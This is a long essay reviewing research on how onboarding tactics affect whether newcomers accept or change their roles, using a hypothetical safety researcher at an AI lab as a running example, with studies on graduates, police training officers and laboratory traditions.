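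According to King and Sethi (1997) in *A Re-Examination Of The Impact Of Socialization Practices On The Role Adjustment*, his main reason was that structured onboarding gives newcomers information that makes their entry less uncertain. With a fixed timetable, for example, they know what will happen and when. Newcomers who have been told what to expect can adopt the organization's account of the job instead of having to come up with their own.

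Van Maanen and Schein also thought an uncertain timetable was unsettling, but they expected it to make recruits cautious, while Jones expected recruits to work out their own version of the job. King and Sethi describe a mechanism that would support Jones's prediction. They say training and orientation sessions give newcomers "scripts" for how to behave, and people without scripts fall back on what they learned in earlier jobs, which may be new to this employer.

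Investiture also reduces uncertainty, because supportive colleagues let newcomers know where they stand. It gives newcomers less reason to doubt those colleagues' view of the work, too. Van Maanen and Schein had thought that newcomers who could keep their identity would also keep their ideas.

Each side may have been right about the people it had in mind. A marine recruit under divestiture can't leave and has lost contact with almost anyone who might take a different view. An MBA graduate whose new colleagues dismiss everything she learned at her last firm can complain to friends that evening and apply for other jobs, so she may well conclude that her colleagues are wrong.

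### What the graduates reported

The graduates answered one questionnaire before they started work and another about five months into their jobs. They described both their onboarding and their role orientation in the later one, so the study's main result compares answers that each graduate gave on a single occasion, even though the study followed them over time.

Jones measured the tactics with 30 statements, five for each pair. One that QIC-WD quotes is "This organization puts all newcomers through the same set of learning experiences." A graduate who had trained alone might have had to guess whether this was true.

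Another statement in the serial scale is that experienced members see advising or training newcomers as one of their main responsibilities. Unlike Van Maanen and Schein's definition, it doesn't require those members to have the same kind of role as the newcomer. If the engineers on the training team taught Ruth well, she would probably agree with the statement, even though her onboarding would be disjunctive by their definition. She would score lower on another item, about access to people who had done her job before. Her total score would combine how much help she got with whether she had a predecessor.

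This matters for applying Jones's results to embedded onboarding, in which a safety hire starts out in a team that builds models or products and learns the job from its members. We can't tell from his serial score whether newcomers accept a role because they have someone to copy or because colleagues of any kind teach them. Ruth has little to fear from the engineers if the cause is having someone to copy, but if it is being taught, they could affect her much as a predecessor would.

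The role orientation scale has five items. One is "I have changed the mission or purpose of my role", which is close to role innovation in Van Maanen and Schein's sense. Another is about changing the procedures for doing the job while being satisfied with its responsibilities, which is content innovation. Jones combined the answers into one score from custodial to innovative, so someone who had changed only methods could get the same score as someone who had changed only the purpose. His result therefore can't test Van Maanen and Schein's separate predictions about role and content innovation.

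All five items are about the respondent's own job, so a graduate's score doesn't show whether she ever challenged the company's strategy.

### The correlations

Serial tactics had a correlation of −.53 with innovative role orientation, so graduates who reported more guidance from experienced colleagues tended to report making fewer changes to their roles. The correlation was −.47 for fixed timetables, −.35 for collective training, −.30 for investiture and −.28 for formal training.

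These correlations differ more than they may seem to. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with the other, which is about 28 percent for serial tactics but only 8 percent for formal training. Knowing that a company had a formal program would help very little in predicting whether a particular graduate in it had changed the job.

Jones also analyzed all the tactics and outcomes together using canonical analysis, which finds the combination of tactics most closely related to a combination of outcomes. According to King and Sethi, he found two patterns. Investiture, serial, sequential and fixed tactics were associated with high job satisfaction and commitment, and with few conflicting or unclear demands. Individual, random, variable and disjunctive tactics were associated with innovative role orientation.

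Experienced guides, known steps and a clear timetable were associated with graduates who were more contented but less innovative. A company that asked its recruits only how satisfied they were would see good reasons to add structure, and might not notice if they became less willing to change things.

The canonical analysis also supports one of Jones's two reversals better than the other. Variable timetables are part of the innovative pattern, as he predicted, but divestiture isn't. The evidence that a warm welcome discourages innovation therefore comes mainly from the simple correlation of −.30. That correlation depends on how well Jones measured investiture, and Ashforth and Saks later revised his measure.

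### Holding one tactic constant

Companies tend to use several structured tactics together, so a tactic can have a sizable correlation with an outcome it doesn't affect. In Jones's sample, collective and serial tactics correlated at .57. Collective training might therefore seem to discourage innovation only because graduates who trained in a group also had more guidance from experienced colleagues.

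A partial correlation is a way to check. It estimates how closely two things, x and y, would go together among people who all had the same score on a third thing, z:

`r(xy.z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))`

Collective tactics correlated .57 with serial tactics, and serial tactics correlated −.53 with innovative orientation. If the link between collective tactics and innovative orientation ran entirely through serial tactics, we'd expect their correlation to be the product of those two numbers, −.30. The actual correlation was −.35, which leaves −.05. Dividing that by the denominator of the partial correlation formula, about .70, gives a correlation of −.07 after controlling for serial tactics.

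The same calculation for serial tactics, with collective training held constant, has a very different result:

| Tactic | Correlation with innovation | With the other tactic held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | −.35 | −.07 |
| Serial | −.53 | −.43 |

Guidance from experienced colleagues was clearly related to innovation, even among graduates with equal scores for group training. Group training made almost no difference to innovation once scores for guidance were equal. For Ruth, this suggests that who teaches her the job, and how much they teach, matters more than whether she arrives with a dozen other fellows.

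This calculation uses Jones's published table, not his original data, and has several limits, including a sample of 102, which leaves a lot of room for chance. The 95 percent range runs from about −.26 to .13 for collective training and from about −.58 to −.26 for serial tactics, so the sample is compatible with a modest effect of collective training.

Random error in the graduates' answers is less of a worry. If only 80 percent of the variation in each of the three scores reflected real differences between people, correcting for this would move the figure for collective training to about .07, still close to zero, and strengthen the one for serial tactics to about −.56.

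A bigger problem is that collective training may itself lead to more serial guidance. A company might start a class for its recruits and then assign senior staff to teach it. Holding the guidance constant would then remove part of the class's effect. The calculation also leaves out the other four pairs of tactics. One of these, fixed timetables, correlated strongly with innovation and may account for some of the link between serial tactics and innovation.

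### Confidence in the new job

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what a task requires. Jones expected it to change how strongly onboarding affected newcomers. Newcomers who doubt they can do the job have more reason to adopt their colleagues' way of doing it than those who feel confident enough to try their own.

His results supported this. Structured onboarding was associated with a more strongly custodial orientation among graduates with low self-efficacy. Jones compared the correlations in subgroups of graduates after converting them with Fisher's r-to-z transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where the differences between them can be compared fairly.

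Subgroup comparisons need large samples, and this study had only 102 graduates. If Jones had split them in half, the difference between a correlation of −.60 in one half and −.30 in the other would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A study this size can therefore detect only large differences, and it often exaggerates the ones it detects.

If the finding is right, Ruth's confidence could depend on which team the lab puts her on. She has spent four years testing models and probably feels able to judge a test. On the training team she would also need to understand how engineers train a very large model, and she may never have trained one. She could therefore be easier to influence there than in the safety group, even if her colleagues on both teams had equally firm opinions.

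### One person's account of everything

Each graduate described both the onboarding and their own response to it, so the two descriptions could be correlated for reasons unrelated to onboarding. Researchers call this common-source bias. For example, a graduate who is unhappy at work may remember being left alone and also find fault with every procedure. On one of the five role orientation items, graduates rate whether the job's procedures are generally appropriate, and disagreement counts toward an innovative score, which makes this bias more likely.

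The partial correlation formula gives a rough estimate of how strong the bias from contentment would have to be to explain these links. If contentment correlated .40 with serial scores and −.40 with innovation scores, holding it constant would reduce the serial link only from −.53 to about −.44. To remove the link completely, both correlations would need to be about .73 in size, which seems too high for a passing mood. The same moderate bias would halve the link with formal training, from −.28 to about −.14.

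Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Newcomers who keep trying to change how their jobs are done may annoy their colleagues, and so get less guidance and a colder welcome. Some may ignore advice and later report that they had little. Managers might also send hesitant recruits on courses and leave independent-looking ones alone. Graduates who wanted more freedom in their work may have avoided companies known for their training programs. In all of these cases, innovation would be correlated with unstructured onboarding even if the onboarding had no effect on it.

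The questionnaire the graduates answered before starting work doesn't solve this, because it could record how confident they were but not how they approached jobs they hadn't begun. An experiment could do better if, for example, a company with 100 recruits randomly assigned experienced guides to half of them. Supervisors who didn't know which recruits had guides could then report what each recruit had changed.

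The later questionnaire, at five months, may also have come too early for some graduates. Some training programs for MBA graduates last a year or more, so a graduate in one of them might not yet have had a regular job to change. She would report a lot of structure and little innovation, but that wouldn't mean she had accepted the status quo. Ashforth and Saks gave newcomers more time by surveying them again at ten months.

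The job itself could also explain part of the result. King and Sethi report that West, Nicholson and Rees found that onboarding for newly created jobs tended to be individual, informal, random and disjunctive. A newly created job usually has few settled procedures, so its holder has to invent some. A graduate sent to open an office in another city would therefore have unstructured onboarding and plenty of room to innovate, while one who joined a bank's loan department would have a training program and a thick manual. The two would fit Jones's correlation even if swapping their onboarding would not have changed what either did.

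## What later studies found, and what they stopped measuring

Researchers repeated Jones's comparison with other newcomers during the 1990s, and most also found that people with structured onboarding tended to accept their roles as given. Researchers then turned to how well newcomers settle in, and the largest summary of the research now leaves out role orientation.

### Graduates, computing staff and expatriates

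For a study published in 1990, Natalie Allen and John Meyer surveyed recent university graduates six and twelve months into their jobs. Structured onboarding was associated with less role innovation both times, and serial tactics were the strongest predictor. The twelve-month result is useful because some of Jones's graduates may still have been in training when surveyed at five months.

Ashforth and Saks surveyed 295 business graduates in Canada, nearly three times as many as Jones, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They measured attempted and actual role innovation separately, and graduates with more structured onboarding reported less of both. If these graduates had been as keen as others to change things but faced more rules, they would have reported as many attempts and fewer successes. Some of them may have been content with the role, while others may have learned early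 that proposals led to no change. A more receptive manager might get the second group to try again.

The graduates with more structured onboarding also reported less stress and identified more strongly with the organization, meaning that they saw its successes and failures as partly their own. This could make dissent more or less likely, because an engineer who takes the company's failures personally has a reason to warn it about problems but also a reason to believe that no warning is needed.

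Business graduates are a narrow group for testing a general theory. King and Sethi (1998), in *The Impact of Socialization on the Role Adjustment of Information Systems Professionals*, surveyed 160 newly hired computing staff in five cities. They too found that institutionalized tactics were associated with a custodial orientation and individualized tactics with an innovative one. Of these samples, theirs is the closest to Ruth's line of work. But a lab that hires its first safety researcher for a training team may not know what it wants from them, while a company that hires someone to maintain a payroll database usually does.

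In *Socializing American Expatriate Managers Overseas* (1992), Stewart Black studied American managers posted abroad. He defined role innovation as the extent to which they changed the procedures and objectives of their jobs. Serial tactics were associated with less role innovation, as in the other studies, but collective tactics were associated with more. The strength of both associations depended on how long a manager had worked for the company.

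This result doesn't fit Jones's single scale, but it does fit Van Maanen and Schein's combination for content innovation, which pairs group training with having no predecessor to copy. One possible explanation is that managers who prepare for foreign postings together come from different parts of the company and compare how each does things. A group course may also teach them enough about the country to see which of head office's procedures won't work there.

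This is mildly reassuring for Ruth about starting in a cohort of fellows. Group training was associated with more innovation among Black's expatriates, and had little association with it in Jones's sample once guidance was held constant. The findings on serial tactics are more consistent. These tactics were associated with less innovation among Jones's graduates, Allen and Meyer's graduates and Black's expatriates.

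### From role orientation to adjustment

In 2007, two teams published meta-analyses of this research, statistically combining the results of many studies. Alan Saks, Krista Uggerslev and Neil Fassina pooled 30 articles on socialization tactics. They kept role orientation as an outcome and found that structured tactics were associated with a custodial orientation. They also found that the link between tactics and how newcomers fared was stronger for recent graduates than for others.

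The other team, Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007), combined 70 samples in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* to test a three-stage model. In this model, onboarding and the newcomer's own search for information lead to adjustment, which then leads to satisfaction, commitment, better performance and a lower chance of quitting. The team defined adjustment as role clarity, self-efficacy and social acceptance, and left out role orientation.

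The 2025 review by Bauer and colleagues builds on that model. Structured tactics overall correlated between .24 and .40 with four measures of adjustment: social acceptance, role clarity, task mastery and perceived fit. Social tactics (serial onboarding and investiture) had the largest correlations, from .29 to .47. Known steps and timetables came next in most cases, from .23 to .43, and group and formal training had the smallest, from .10 to .30. The later outcomes in the model are job satisfaction, commitment, intention to quit, actual quitting, performance and well-being. Role orientation is not among them, and the review mentions innovation as an outcome for future research to predict.

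Researchers have good reasons to study adjustment. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a third of new hires leave within their first year, and an employer who has just paid to recruit someone wants to know how to keep them. Adjustment is also relevant in any job, while role innovation may be unwelcome in some. An airline, for example, wouldn't want a new pilot to redefine the purpose of the checklist.

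But changing the outcome measured also changes which kinds of onboarding look good. A more recent meta-analysis of newcomer learning covers 82 papers published between 1986 and 2024, including the studies by Jones, by Ashforth and Saks, and by King and Sethi. All three measured role orientation, but the list of results in the meta-analysis's supplement, *Supplemental Material 1. Example Code of Meta-Analyses Syntax in R*, includes only their correlations between tactics and role ambiguity, which means not knowing what others expect in the job. The last column below averages the three studies, giving more weight to the larger ones.

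| Tactic | Jones | Ashforth and Saks | King and Sethi | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | −.59 | −.44 | −.42 | −.46 |
| Sequential | −.51 | −.38 | −.49 | −.44 |
| Fixed | −.53 | −.41 | −.38 | −.42 |
| Collective | −.28 | −.24 | −.21 | −.24 |
| Formal | −.27 | −.17 | −.28 | −.22 |

(The table omits investiture because the supplement lists King and Sethi's correlation for it as +.64. That would mean that a warm welcome left their computing staff much more confused. It is probably a slip in the sign or a difference in scoring, since King and Sethi report that structured tactics reduced ambiguity.)

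In this table, serial tactics, which give each recruit an experienced guide, have the strongest link to a clear understanding of the job. Among the graduates Jones studied, they also had the strongest link to doing the job without changing how it was done. The meta-analysis used Jones's result on clarity but not this second one, so a manager who saw only the table would give every recruit an experienced guide without knowing about the second link.

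The benefits of structure may be a little smaller than the published studies suggest. The supplement checked for missing studies and found signs that weak results on tactics and learning were under-represented. Adding ten hypothetical studies to balance the set gave a corrected correlation of .28, with a 95 percent range from .18 to .38. This is still a real association, and the supplement concluded that publication bias did not threaten its findings.

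### What a well-adjusted newcomer may think

After a year on the training team, Ruth might have come to agree with the lab's pace, or she might still think that it releases models too fast and say so most weeks. Either way, she could know what her job is, run the tests well and eat lunch with engineers who like her. Her scores for role clarity, task mastery and social acceptance would then be the same, so we couldn't tell from them whether she still disagreed with the lab's pace.

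Perceived fit, a newcomer's sense of being well matched to the organization, might separate them, but the Ruth who disagrees with the company's direction would probably report a worse fit and so count as less well adjusted. An onboarding program that talked her out of her objections could raise her score. Bauer and colleagues found that fit correlated .46 with job satisfaction but had no significant link with performance, so a high score is better evidence of satisfaction than of performance.

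Poor adjustment isn't evidence of independent judgment either. A researcher who doesn't know which tests she is responsible for is confused, and she would be in a weak position to object to anything. To persuade managers that a result is alarming, Ruth has to know what a normal result looks like and which managers decide on releases, and some of those managers have to be willing to talk to her. Good onboarding could give her all of this without changing her mind about the release schedule.

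### When structured onboarding goes with speaking up

Some recent studies have looked at employee voice, which is closer to dissent than adjustment is, and their results are more favorable to structured onboarding. An undated study from Beijing, *Institutionalized socialization tactics as predictors of voice behavior among new employees*, followed 221 young employees and found that those with more structured onboarding were better adjusted and spoke up more. The researchers proposed that structured onboarding helps newcomers adjust, which in turn leads them to speak up.

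Liao, Zhou and Yin (2022), in *Effect of Organizational Socialization of New Employees on Team Innovation Performance*, collected data in two stages from 352 new employees and 88 leaders at Chinese companies known for innovation. They distinguished promotive voice (suggesting improvements) from prohibitive voice (raising concerns about possible harm). Newcomers who had gone through more socialization spoke up more, and through this their teams innovated more.

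Their explanation is almost the reverse of the one behind Jones's study. Onboarding teaches newcomers how the organization works and leads them to identify with it. Employees who identify with an organization want to protect it, so they point out its problems. They also see less risk in doing so, because they no longer feel like outsiders.

This could describe Ruth well. In her second month, she doesn't know whether a worrying test result is unusual or whom to tell about it. A proper introduction to the lab might get her to report it sooner. Reporting a dangerous fault is a form of prohibitive voice and a large part of what a lab hires safety researchers to do.

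It is less clear that Ruth would challenge the lab's strategy. Liao and colleagues argue that well-socialized employees align their interests with the organization's and speak up when something damages those interests. If Ruth came to see the lab's success as her own, she might warn it about a fault that would embarrass it after a release. She would have less reason to say that it should release fewer models, unless she thought the current pace was bad for the lab. She could score high on a questionnaire about how often she raised concerns, whether those concerns were about faults or strategy.

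Raising concerns also seemed to depend on the boss in a way that making suggestions did not. Liao and colleagues found that servant leadership, a style in which leaders put their subordinates' development and needs first, altered the link between socialization and raising concerns (prohibitive voice), but not making suggestions (promotive voice). This makes some sense, since a manager usually loses little by ignoring a suggestion, while a warning may imply that the manager has made a mistake.

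These studies don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because they measure different behavior. Structured onboarding could lead newcomers to change less about how they do their own jobs and speak up more about everything else. A new nurse with a detailed manual might follow it exactly and also know which doctor to tell when a dose looks wrong.

Culture may also play a part, since both studies took place in China and most studies of role orientation took place in North America. Bauer and colleagues found, for example, that group and formal training correlated .35 with social acceptance in more individualistic countries and only .13 in more collectivist and hierarchical ones. But of the 71 cultural differences they tested, 12 were significant, and three or four of those could be due to chance. They didn't test voice or role orientation, so we can only guess whether the Chinese results would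 hold at an American lab.

### How much of this is cause and effect

King and Sethi write that structured tactics "lead to" a custodial orientation, but a survey can't establish cause and effect. None of these studies of role orientation or voice randomly assigned newcomers to structured or unstructured onboarding. Researchers have run a field experiment on how an employer treats newcomers' identities, but that is only one part of the structured pattern.

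Repeating a survey on new people helps rule out chance, but it doesn't fix faults in the questionnaire. Bauer and colleagues complain that Jones's scale measures what newcomers perceive, not what organizations do. Their example is the statement "Other newcomers have been instrumental in helping me to understand my job requirements." A shy recruit and a sociable one who went through the same program might well answer it differently.

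Researchers could check this by surveying many recruits at the same company. If 20 recruits at one bank describe the same onboarding, and 20 at another bank all describe a different one, the scores reflect the banks. If recruits at the same bank disagree, the scores reflect the recruits more than the banks. Bauer and colleagues point out that studies typically survey one person per organization, which makes it impossible to tell these two cases apart.

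Common-source bias could produce both the older and the newer results, because contented newcomers may describe their onboarding as organized, want to change little in their jobs, and say they speak up freely. Surveying people twice helps only partly, because someone contented at four months may still be contented at ten. Reports from other people would help more. In the 2025 review, 40 percent of the studies included data from someone other than the newcomer.

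A rough calculation shows how much selection could explain. Suppose half of a graduating class is inclined to accept a job as it comes and the other half is inclined to change it. If 65 percent of the first half and 35 percent of the second join companies with structured onboarding, structured onboarding will correlate .30 with acceptance even if it has no effect on anyone.

That calculation assumes that people always act on their inclinations. If inclination correlated only .50 with what people later did in their jobs, the same sorting would produce a correlation of .15. Even perfect sorting, with the whole first half joining structured companies and the whole second half avoiding them, would produce .50, slightly less than Jones found for serial tactics. Selection alone could therefore easily explain a weak link, but it could explain a strong one only in combination with some other bias.

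Bauer and colleagues found that newcomers who felt they fitted in less well were somewhat more likely to quit (the correlation between fitting in and quitting was −.16). A survey at ten or twelve months may therefore miss some of the people who disagreed most with the company. If the newcomers who remain accept the status quo, onboarding may have changed their minds, or those who kept their views may have already left.

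Learning from predecessors probably makes newcomers somewhat more accepting of a role. The link has appeared in several groups, and Allen and Meyer still found it at twelve months. An obvious explanation is that people tend to copy what they see. The true effect is probably smaller than the correlations, because contentment, selection and job type are all likely to inflate them. The evidence against group training is much weaker, and the result among expatriates was the opposite.

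If a lab gave Ruth an experienced predecessor to learn from, we should expect her to change the job less. But the little evidence there is on speaking up suggests that she might object more to a release.

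## Learning the job from the people already doing it

In Jones's sample, having experienced colleagues to learn from was the part of onboarding most closely linked to accepting a role (it correlated −.53 with innovation). If experienced colleagues do cause this acceptance, they probably do so through the ordinary help they give any newcomer, mostly without meaning to teach an attitude.

Suppose a new safety inspector at a chemical plant counts 12 alarms on her first shift and doesn't know whether that is a lot. An inspector who has worked there for nine years tells her it was a quiet day, so she treats 12 as normal. When an alarm rings for an hour and nobody comes, he explains that the sensor is faulty. He may be right, but she now has an explanation for the next alarm that nobody answers. Experienced people often use stories to teach newcomers in this way. The College of Policing's *Socialisation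 of student officers* describes an argument that newer officers learn the craft of police work from their elders' "war stories".

She also learns what her colleagues approve of. If she handles alarms the way he does, they are friendly and her first evaluation is good. If she stops a production line because of the faulty sensor, she has to explain herself to several annoyed people. She doesn't have to be timid to prefer his way, since he has nine years of experience and she has a week.

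A few years later she trains the next inspector and tells him that the sensor is faulty. She never checked this herself, and the man who told her has retired. Her recruit hears it from an experienced colleague who sounds sure, so he has little reason to check it either. A practice can continue this way after everyone who knew the reason for it has left.

### A tradition in a dark room

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell staged a succession of this kind in a laboratory for *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961). They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. Participants said aloud how far they thought it had moved. People who judged alone said just under 4 inches on average. In the experimental groups, most of the first members were confederates who secretly worked for the experimenters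 and said 15 or 16 inches.

After each round of judgments, one member left and a new one joined. The confederates left first, and after a few more replacements nobody in the group had ever met one. The estimates still stayed above the natural level for about four or five generations after the last confederate left. They fell gradually as each newcomer's judgment pulled the group back toward what people see when they are alone.

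An error can outlast the people who planted it and still eventually disappear. The groups started about 12 inches too high. If each generation kept 70 percent of the exaggeration it inherited (a figure chosen only for illustration), the excess would be about 8 inches after one generation, 4 after three and 2 after five.

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not keep an arbitrary tradition going against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction", because newcomers kept looking at the light for themselves. In *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture* (1971), Karl Weick and David Gilfillan planted strategies for solving a group task. Groups faithfully handed down a strategy that worked, but soon dropped a more complicated alternative. So a practice may have lasted for years at a company because it is useful, and a newcomer who copies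 it isn't necessarily being gullible.

Still, an arbitrary norm could probably last longer at work than it did in the dark room. Nobody there evaluated the newcomers or shared an office with them afterwards, and the newcomers could see the light for themselves. Ruth can see whether a model failed a test, but she would find it much harder to check whether the failure is bad enough to delay a release. If the engineers tell her that results like this one have always turned out fine, she has little evidence of her own to weigh against theirs.

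### Recruits and their training officers

Van Maanen saw a similar succession in a real job. For *Police Socialization*, he gave questionnaires to 136 recruits in a department he called Union City. The recruits spent 12 weeks at the academy and then six weeks on patrol with a field training officer, an experienced officer. Van Maanen attributed the stability of police work to this tradition of "patrolmen training patrolmen".

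The questionnaires asked recruits how likely hard work was to bring them rewards, such as their supervisor's approval, and how much they wanted those rewards. Over the following months they still wanted the rewards about as much, but came to doubt that hard work would bring them. By the sixth month their attitudes toward the job had begun to resemble those of experienced officers. They seem to have changed their minds more about how the department worked than about what they wanted from it. Ruth could likewise keep wanting slower releases while learning that asking for them gets her nowhere.

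The recruits' doubts were reasonable, because by the seventh month sergeants tended to rate the less motivated recruits as better officers. Talking About Organizations' *Socialization and Occupational Communities* explains that supervisors thought officers who showed initiative made more work and put others at more risk. The sergeants also gave higher ratings to recruits who felt more committed to the department, so they apparently valued loyalty without too much zeal. Recruits' academy rank had almost no correlation (.02) with the sergeants' ratings.

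It is harder to say how much of the change came from the training officers. The recruits' motivation was already falling at the academy, before they had met a training officer. Van Maanen also didn't compare recruits whose training officers had different attitudes, which would have been a more direct test of the officers' influence.

*The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force* (Adger, Ross and Sloan, 2023) makes such a comparison in Dallas. The police department there sends recruits to divisions according to staffing needs, then pairs them with training officers without regard to the recruits' skills or academy performance. This is close to random assignment, so it largely avoids the selection problem in the surveys of graduates. The paper uses records of emergency calls between 2013 and 2019 to work out how often each training officer had used force before meeting a recruit,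 adjusting for the type of call, the neighborhood and the time. It then follows what the recruits did after training.

Recruits whose first training officer was more forceful later used more force themselves. In Dallas, a training officer who was one standard deviation more forceful used force 138 percent more, and their recruits later used it 12 percent more. The difference lasted at least two and a half years. It didn't depend on whether recruits had seen their training officer use force, or on whether the two rode together again later. Adger and colleagues think the recruits picked up a lower threshold for using force. If so, they may have learned it from how their training officers talked about calls and handled the ordinary ones.

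The researchers later published the study in the *American Economic Review*, with a somewhat larger estimate of 14 to 18 percent. According to Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers*, the effect came almost entirely from the first training officer, even though recruits later worked with others. In Dallas the first officer has the recruit for seven weeks, hands them over to two colleagues in turn, and then takes them back for a final three-week evaluation, so the officer who first shows a recruit what is normal also judges them at the end.

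These figures also suggest that one training officer's influence fades quickly. Recruits took on about 9 percent (12 divided by 138) of the difference between their training officer and the average. If they passed on the same share of their own difference when they became training officers, the next generation would use only about 1 percent more force. Adger and colleagues suggest that choosing gentler training officers could reduce force far into the future, because recruits eventually become training officers themselves, but by this calculation the second generation would add little to the reduction. The true share may be higher, though, because officers rarely use force, so a few incidents can make an officer's record misleading.

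A comparison between training officers couldn't detect a habit they all share, even though recruits would meet it in every patrol car and it could last for decades. The Dallas study also can't show whether recruits would invent more without a training officer, since everyone had one. It does show that what newcomers learn depends on who teaches them, and a recruit with a gentler officer learned to be gentler by the same process.

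### Mentors at the computer firm

At the computer firm Epstein studied, newcomers could learn to question managers by copying their colleagues. One supervisor told her that engineers there were "not expected to take the direction of management at face value", so a recruit who wanted to fit in would have had to learn to argue with managers too.

Her 13 supervisors came from about 200 in the engineering group. The firm had grown by more than 20 percent a year for six years. The official mentors were usually one or more levels above the newcomers, and they gave more help to recruits straight from college than to people who had worked elsewhere.

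These mentors complicate Epstein's finding that six of the theory's seven predictions held. She classified the onboarding as disjunctive, meaning that newcomers had no predecessors to copy. She reasoned that in such a fast-growing group the people teaching newcomers were likely to be fairly new themselves, and that careers varied too much for anyone to follow another person's path. But she admitted that the mentors might count as role models. A senior engineer teaching a junior one looks more like serial onboarding, and if we count the mentors that way, only five predictions held.

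Two of those five, on individual and informal onboarding, were also easy to satisfy. In *Organizational Socialization to Innovativeness*, a shorter account of the same interviews, Epstein (1983) labels the results of both kinds of onboarding "situational", so the theory would have fitted a firm full of conformists just as well.

The failed prediction is more informative. Eight supervisors said the group had no set timetable for promotion, and the interviews suggest why this might not have made engineers cautious. The firm was short of people at every level, and one supervisor thought it was growing too fast for career planning to matter much. Engineers who disliked their manager could transfer to another group, and everyone's salary came up for review once a year in any case. An uncertain timetable is less frightening when no single manager can hold an engineer back, so the same arrangement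 might well produce caution at a firm that had stopped growing.

This doesn't show that the mentors made anyone inventive. Epstein attributed the engineers' individuality to selection. Five or six of the supervisors offered her a job during the interviews, apparently because she seemed to fit in, though she wasn't sure most of them meant it.

The supervisors were also describing their own practice, though one did tell Epstein that a lot of people failed there and that "it's our fault". Project leaders oversaw the engineers' technical work and mentors helped with it, so the interviews left out many of the people newcomers learned from. Epstein took a lack of opposing answers as a sign that the supervisors agreed, but her questions were open-ended and some supervisors may not have mentioned a topic.

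Epstein compared what the supervisors told her with an earlier master's thesis on how newcomers at the same firm saw their first months, and found many similarities. But she didn't measure the newcomers' role orientation, so we don't know whether they questioned managers as readily as the supervisors believed.

### Passing on a habit of questioning

A mentor who questions things could influence Ruth in the same way as one who accepts them. Suppose whenever a test gives a worrying result, her mentor asks who has read it and what they decided. Ruth would come to think of asking as part of the job. When she heard nothing more about a result, she would ask what had happened to it, and her mentor would be pleased.

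A newcomer who repeats her mentor's complaints can easily be mistaken for one who has learned to question things herself. Suppose Ruth's mentor always objects that the lab's tests are too short. If the lab makes them longer and Ruth still objects to their length, she has only learned the complaint. Noticing that the longer tests reuse questions the model saw during training would show that she has learned to look for faults. The clearest sign would be an objection to something her mentor had approved.

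To find out whether mentors cause any of this, a lab could copy the comparison in Dallas:

- Before any newcomers arrive, it would record how often each mentor had objected to a test, a plan or a release date in the past year.
- It would then assign newcomers to mentors at random, since skeptical newcomers would otherwise tend to choose skeptical mentors.
- A year or two later, when the newcomers had moved on to other colleagues, it would count their own objections. Objections to the company's strategy would need a separate count from objections to how colleagues run a test.

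A lab that already pairs fellows with mentors would mainly have to change how it matches them, but it would have few newcomers to study. With 20 newcomers under skeptical mentors and 20 under accepting ones, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. It would probably miss a modest effect like the one in Dallas, which researchers found using records of 3.9 million calls.

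The lab should also count objections that newcomers raise in private, such as in comments on a draft. Otherwise a mentor who taught people to object tactfully would appear to have taught them not to object. Even with a complete count, the lab would need to judge the quality of the objections, because a newcomer who objects to every release may have stopped looking at the results.

Ruth would be the training team's first safety researcher, so she would have no predecessor to learn from. If she had got used to release dates that never move by the time the team hired a second, she would probably teach the newcomer to plan around them.

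## Affirming or stripping away who the newcomer was

Ruth's new colleagues can value her past as an academic and a critic (investiture) or expect her to get over it (divestiture). Van Maanen and Schein expected investiture to lead newcomers to change the role, while Jones expected newcomers who experienced it to accept the role as it was.

An organization can welcome a newcomer by showing that it wants her ideas, which gives her permission to change things. It can also reassure her that she is doing fine, which gives her less reason to change them. Van Maanen and Schein's prediction depends on the first message and Jones's on the second, so both could be right about different welcomes.

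What the employer affirms also matters. *From Outsiders to Insiders* (Kuang, 2023) quotes the original definition, in which investiture affirms "the viability and usefulness of the personal characteristics" that newcomers bring. Usefulness here means usefulness to the organization. The lab has an obvious use for Ruth's skill at testing models, but its managers may disagree about whether her opinion of the release schedule is useful.

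### Friendly colleagues and an affirmed identity

Jones measured investiture with five statements. Two are about whether colleagues have been supportive and gone out of their way to help, and a third is about whether the newcomer feels her skills matter. Only the other two are about pressure to change: whether she had to alter her attitudes and values to be accepted, and whether colleagues kept her at a distance until she conformed.

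Suppose the engineers on the training team are kind to Ruth. They fix her computer and save her a seat at lunch, but they gently change the subject whenever she mentions the release date, and she learns not to bring it up. She would agree with the statements about friendliness and perhaps admit to some pressure, so she would score in the middle or higher. At Epstein's computer firm, by contrast, newcomers had to sink or swim, but one supervisor said that people could make their own rules. An engineer there might get the same score as Ruth, although Van Maanen and Schein would expect the engineer to innovate and Ruth to conform.

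The divestiture end of Jones's scale has a similar problem. Kuang points out that divestiture originally meant an effort to strip something away, but came to mean a lack of support. A lab that ignored Ruth could therefore look the same on the scale as a lab that told her to stop being a critic.

Ashforth, Saks and their colleague Raymond Lee tried to improve the measure by writing new questions closer to Van Maanen and Schein's definition, which they compared with Jones's. According to Thomas, the new questions separated investiture from the other tactics more cleanly, but there was no major difference between the two versions. Both were also rather unreliable, with reliabilities of .66 and .68, when researchers usually want at least .70. At those levels, about a third of the variation in people's scores was noise.

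The two versions may have given similar results because the respondents were business graduates. Employers generally hire such graduates for the abilities and values they picked up during their education, so they have little reason to strip these away. Thomas suggests that this could explain why investiture goes with structured onboarding in studies of graduates. The graduates' colleagues probably range from warm to indifferent, so neither version of the questions could show much about people whose employer tries to change them.

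Kuang goes further and treats investiture and divestiture as two separate tactics, which an organization can use together. Her version of divestiture is mild and consists mostly of teaching newcomers the organization's values. A manager could tell Ruth that the lab hired her for her independence, and an hour later explain that people there settle disagreements in private. Kuang's first study supported treating the tactics separately, since it found that divestiture was more than the absence of investiture.

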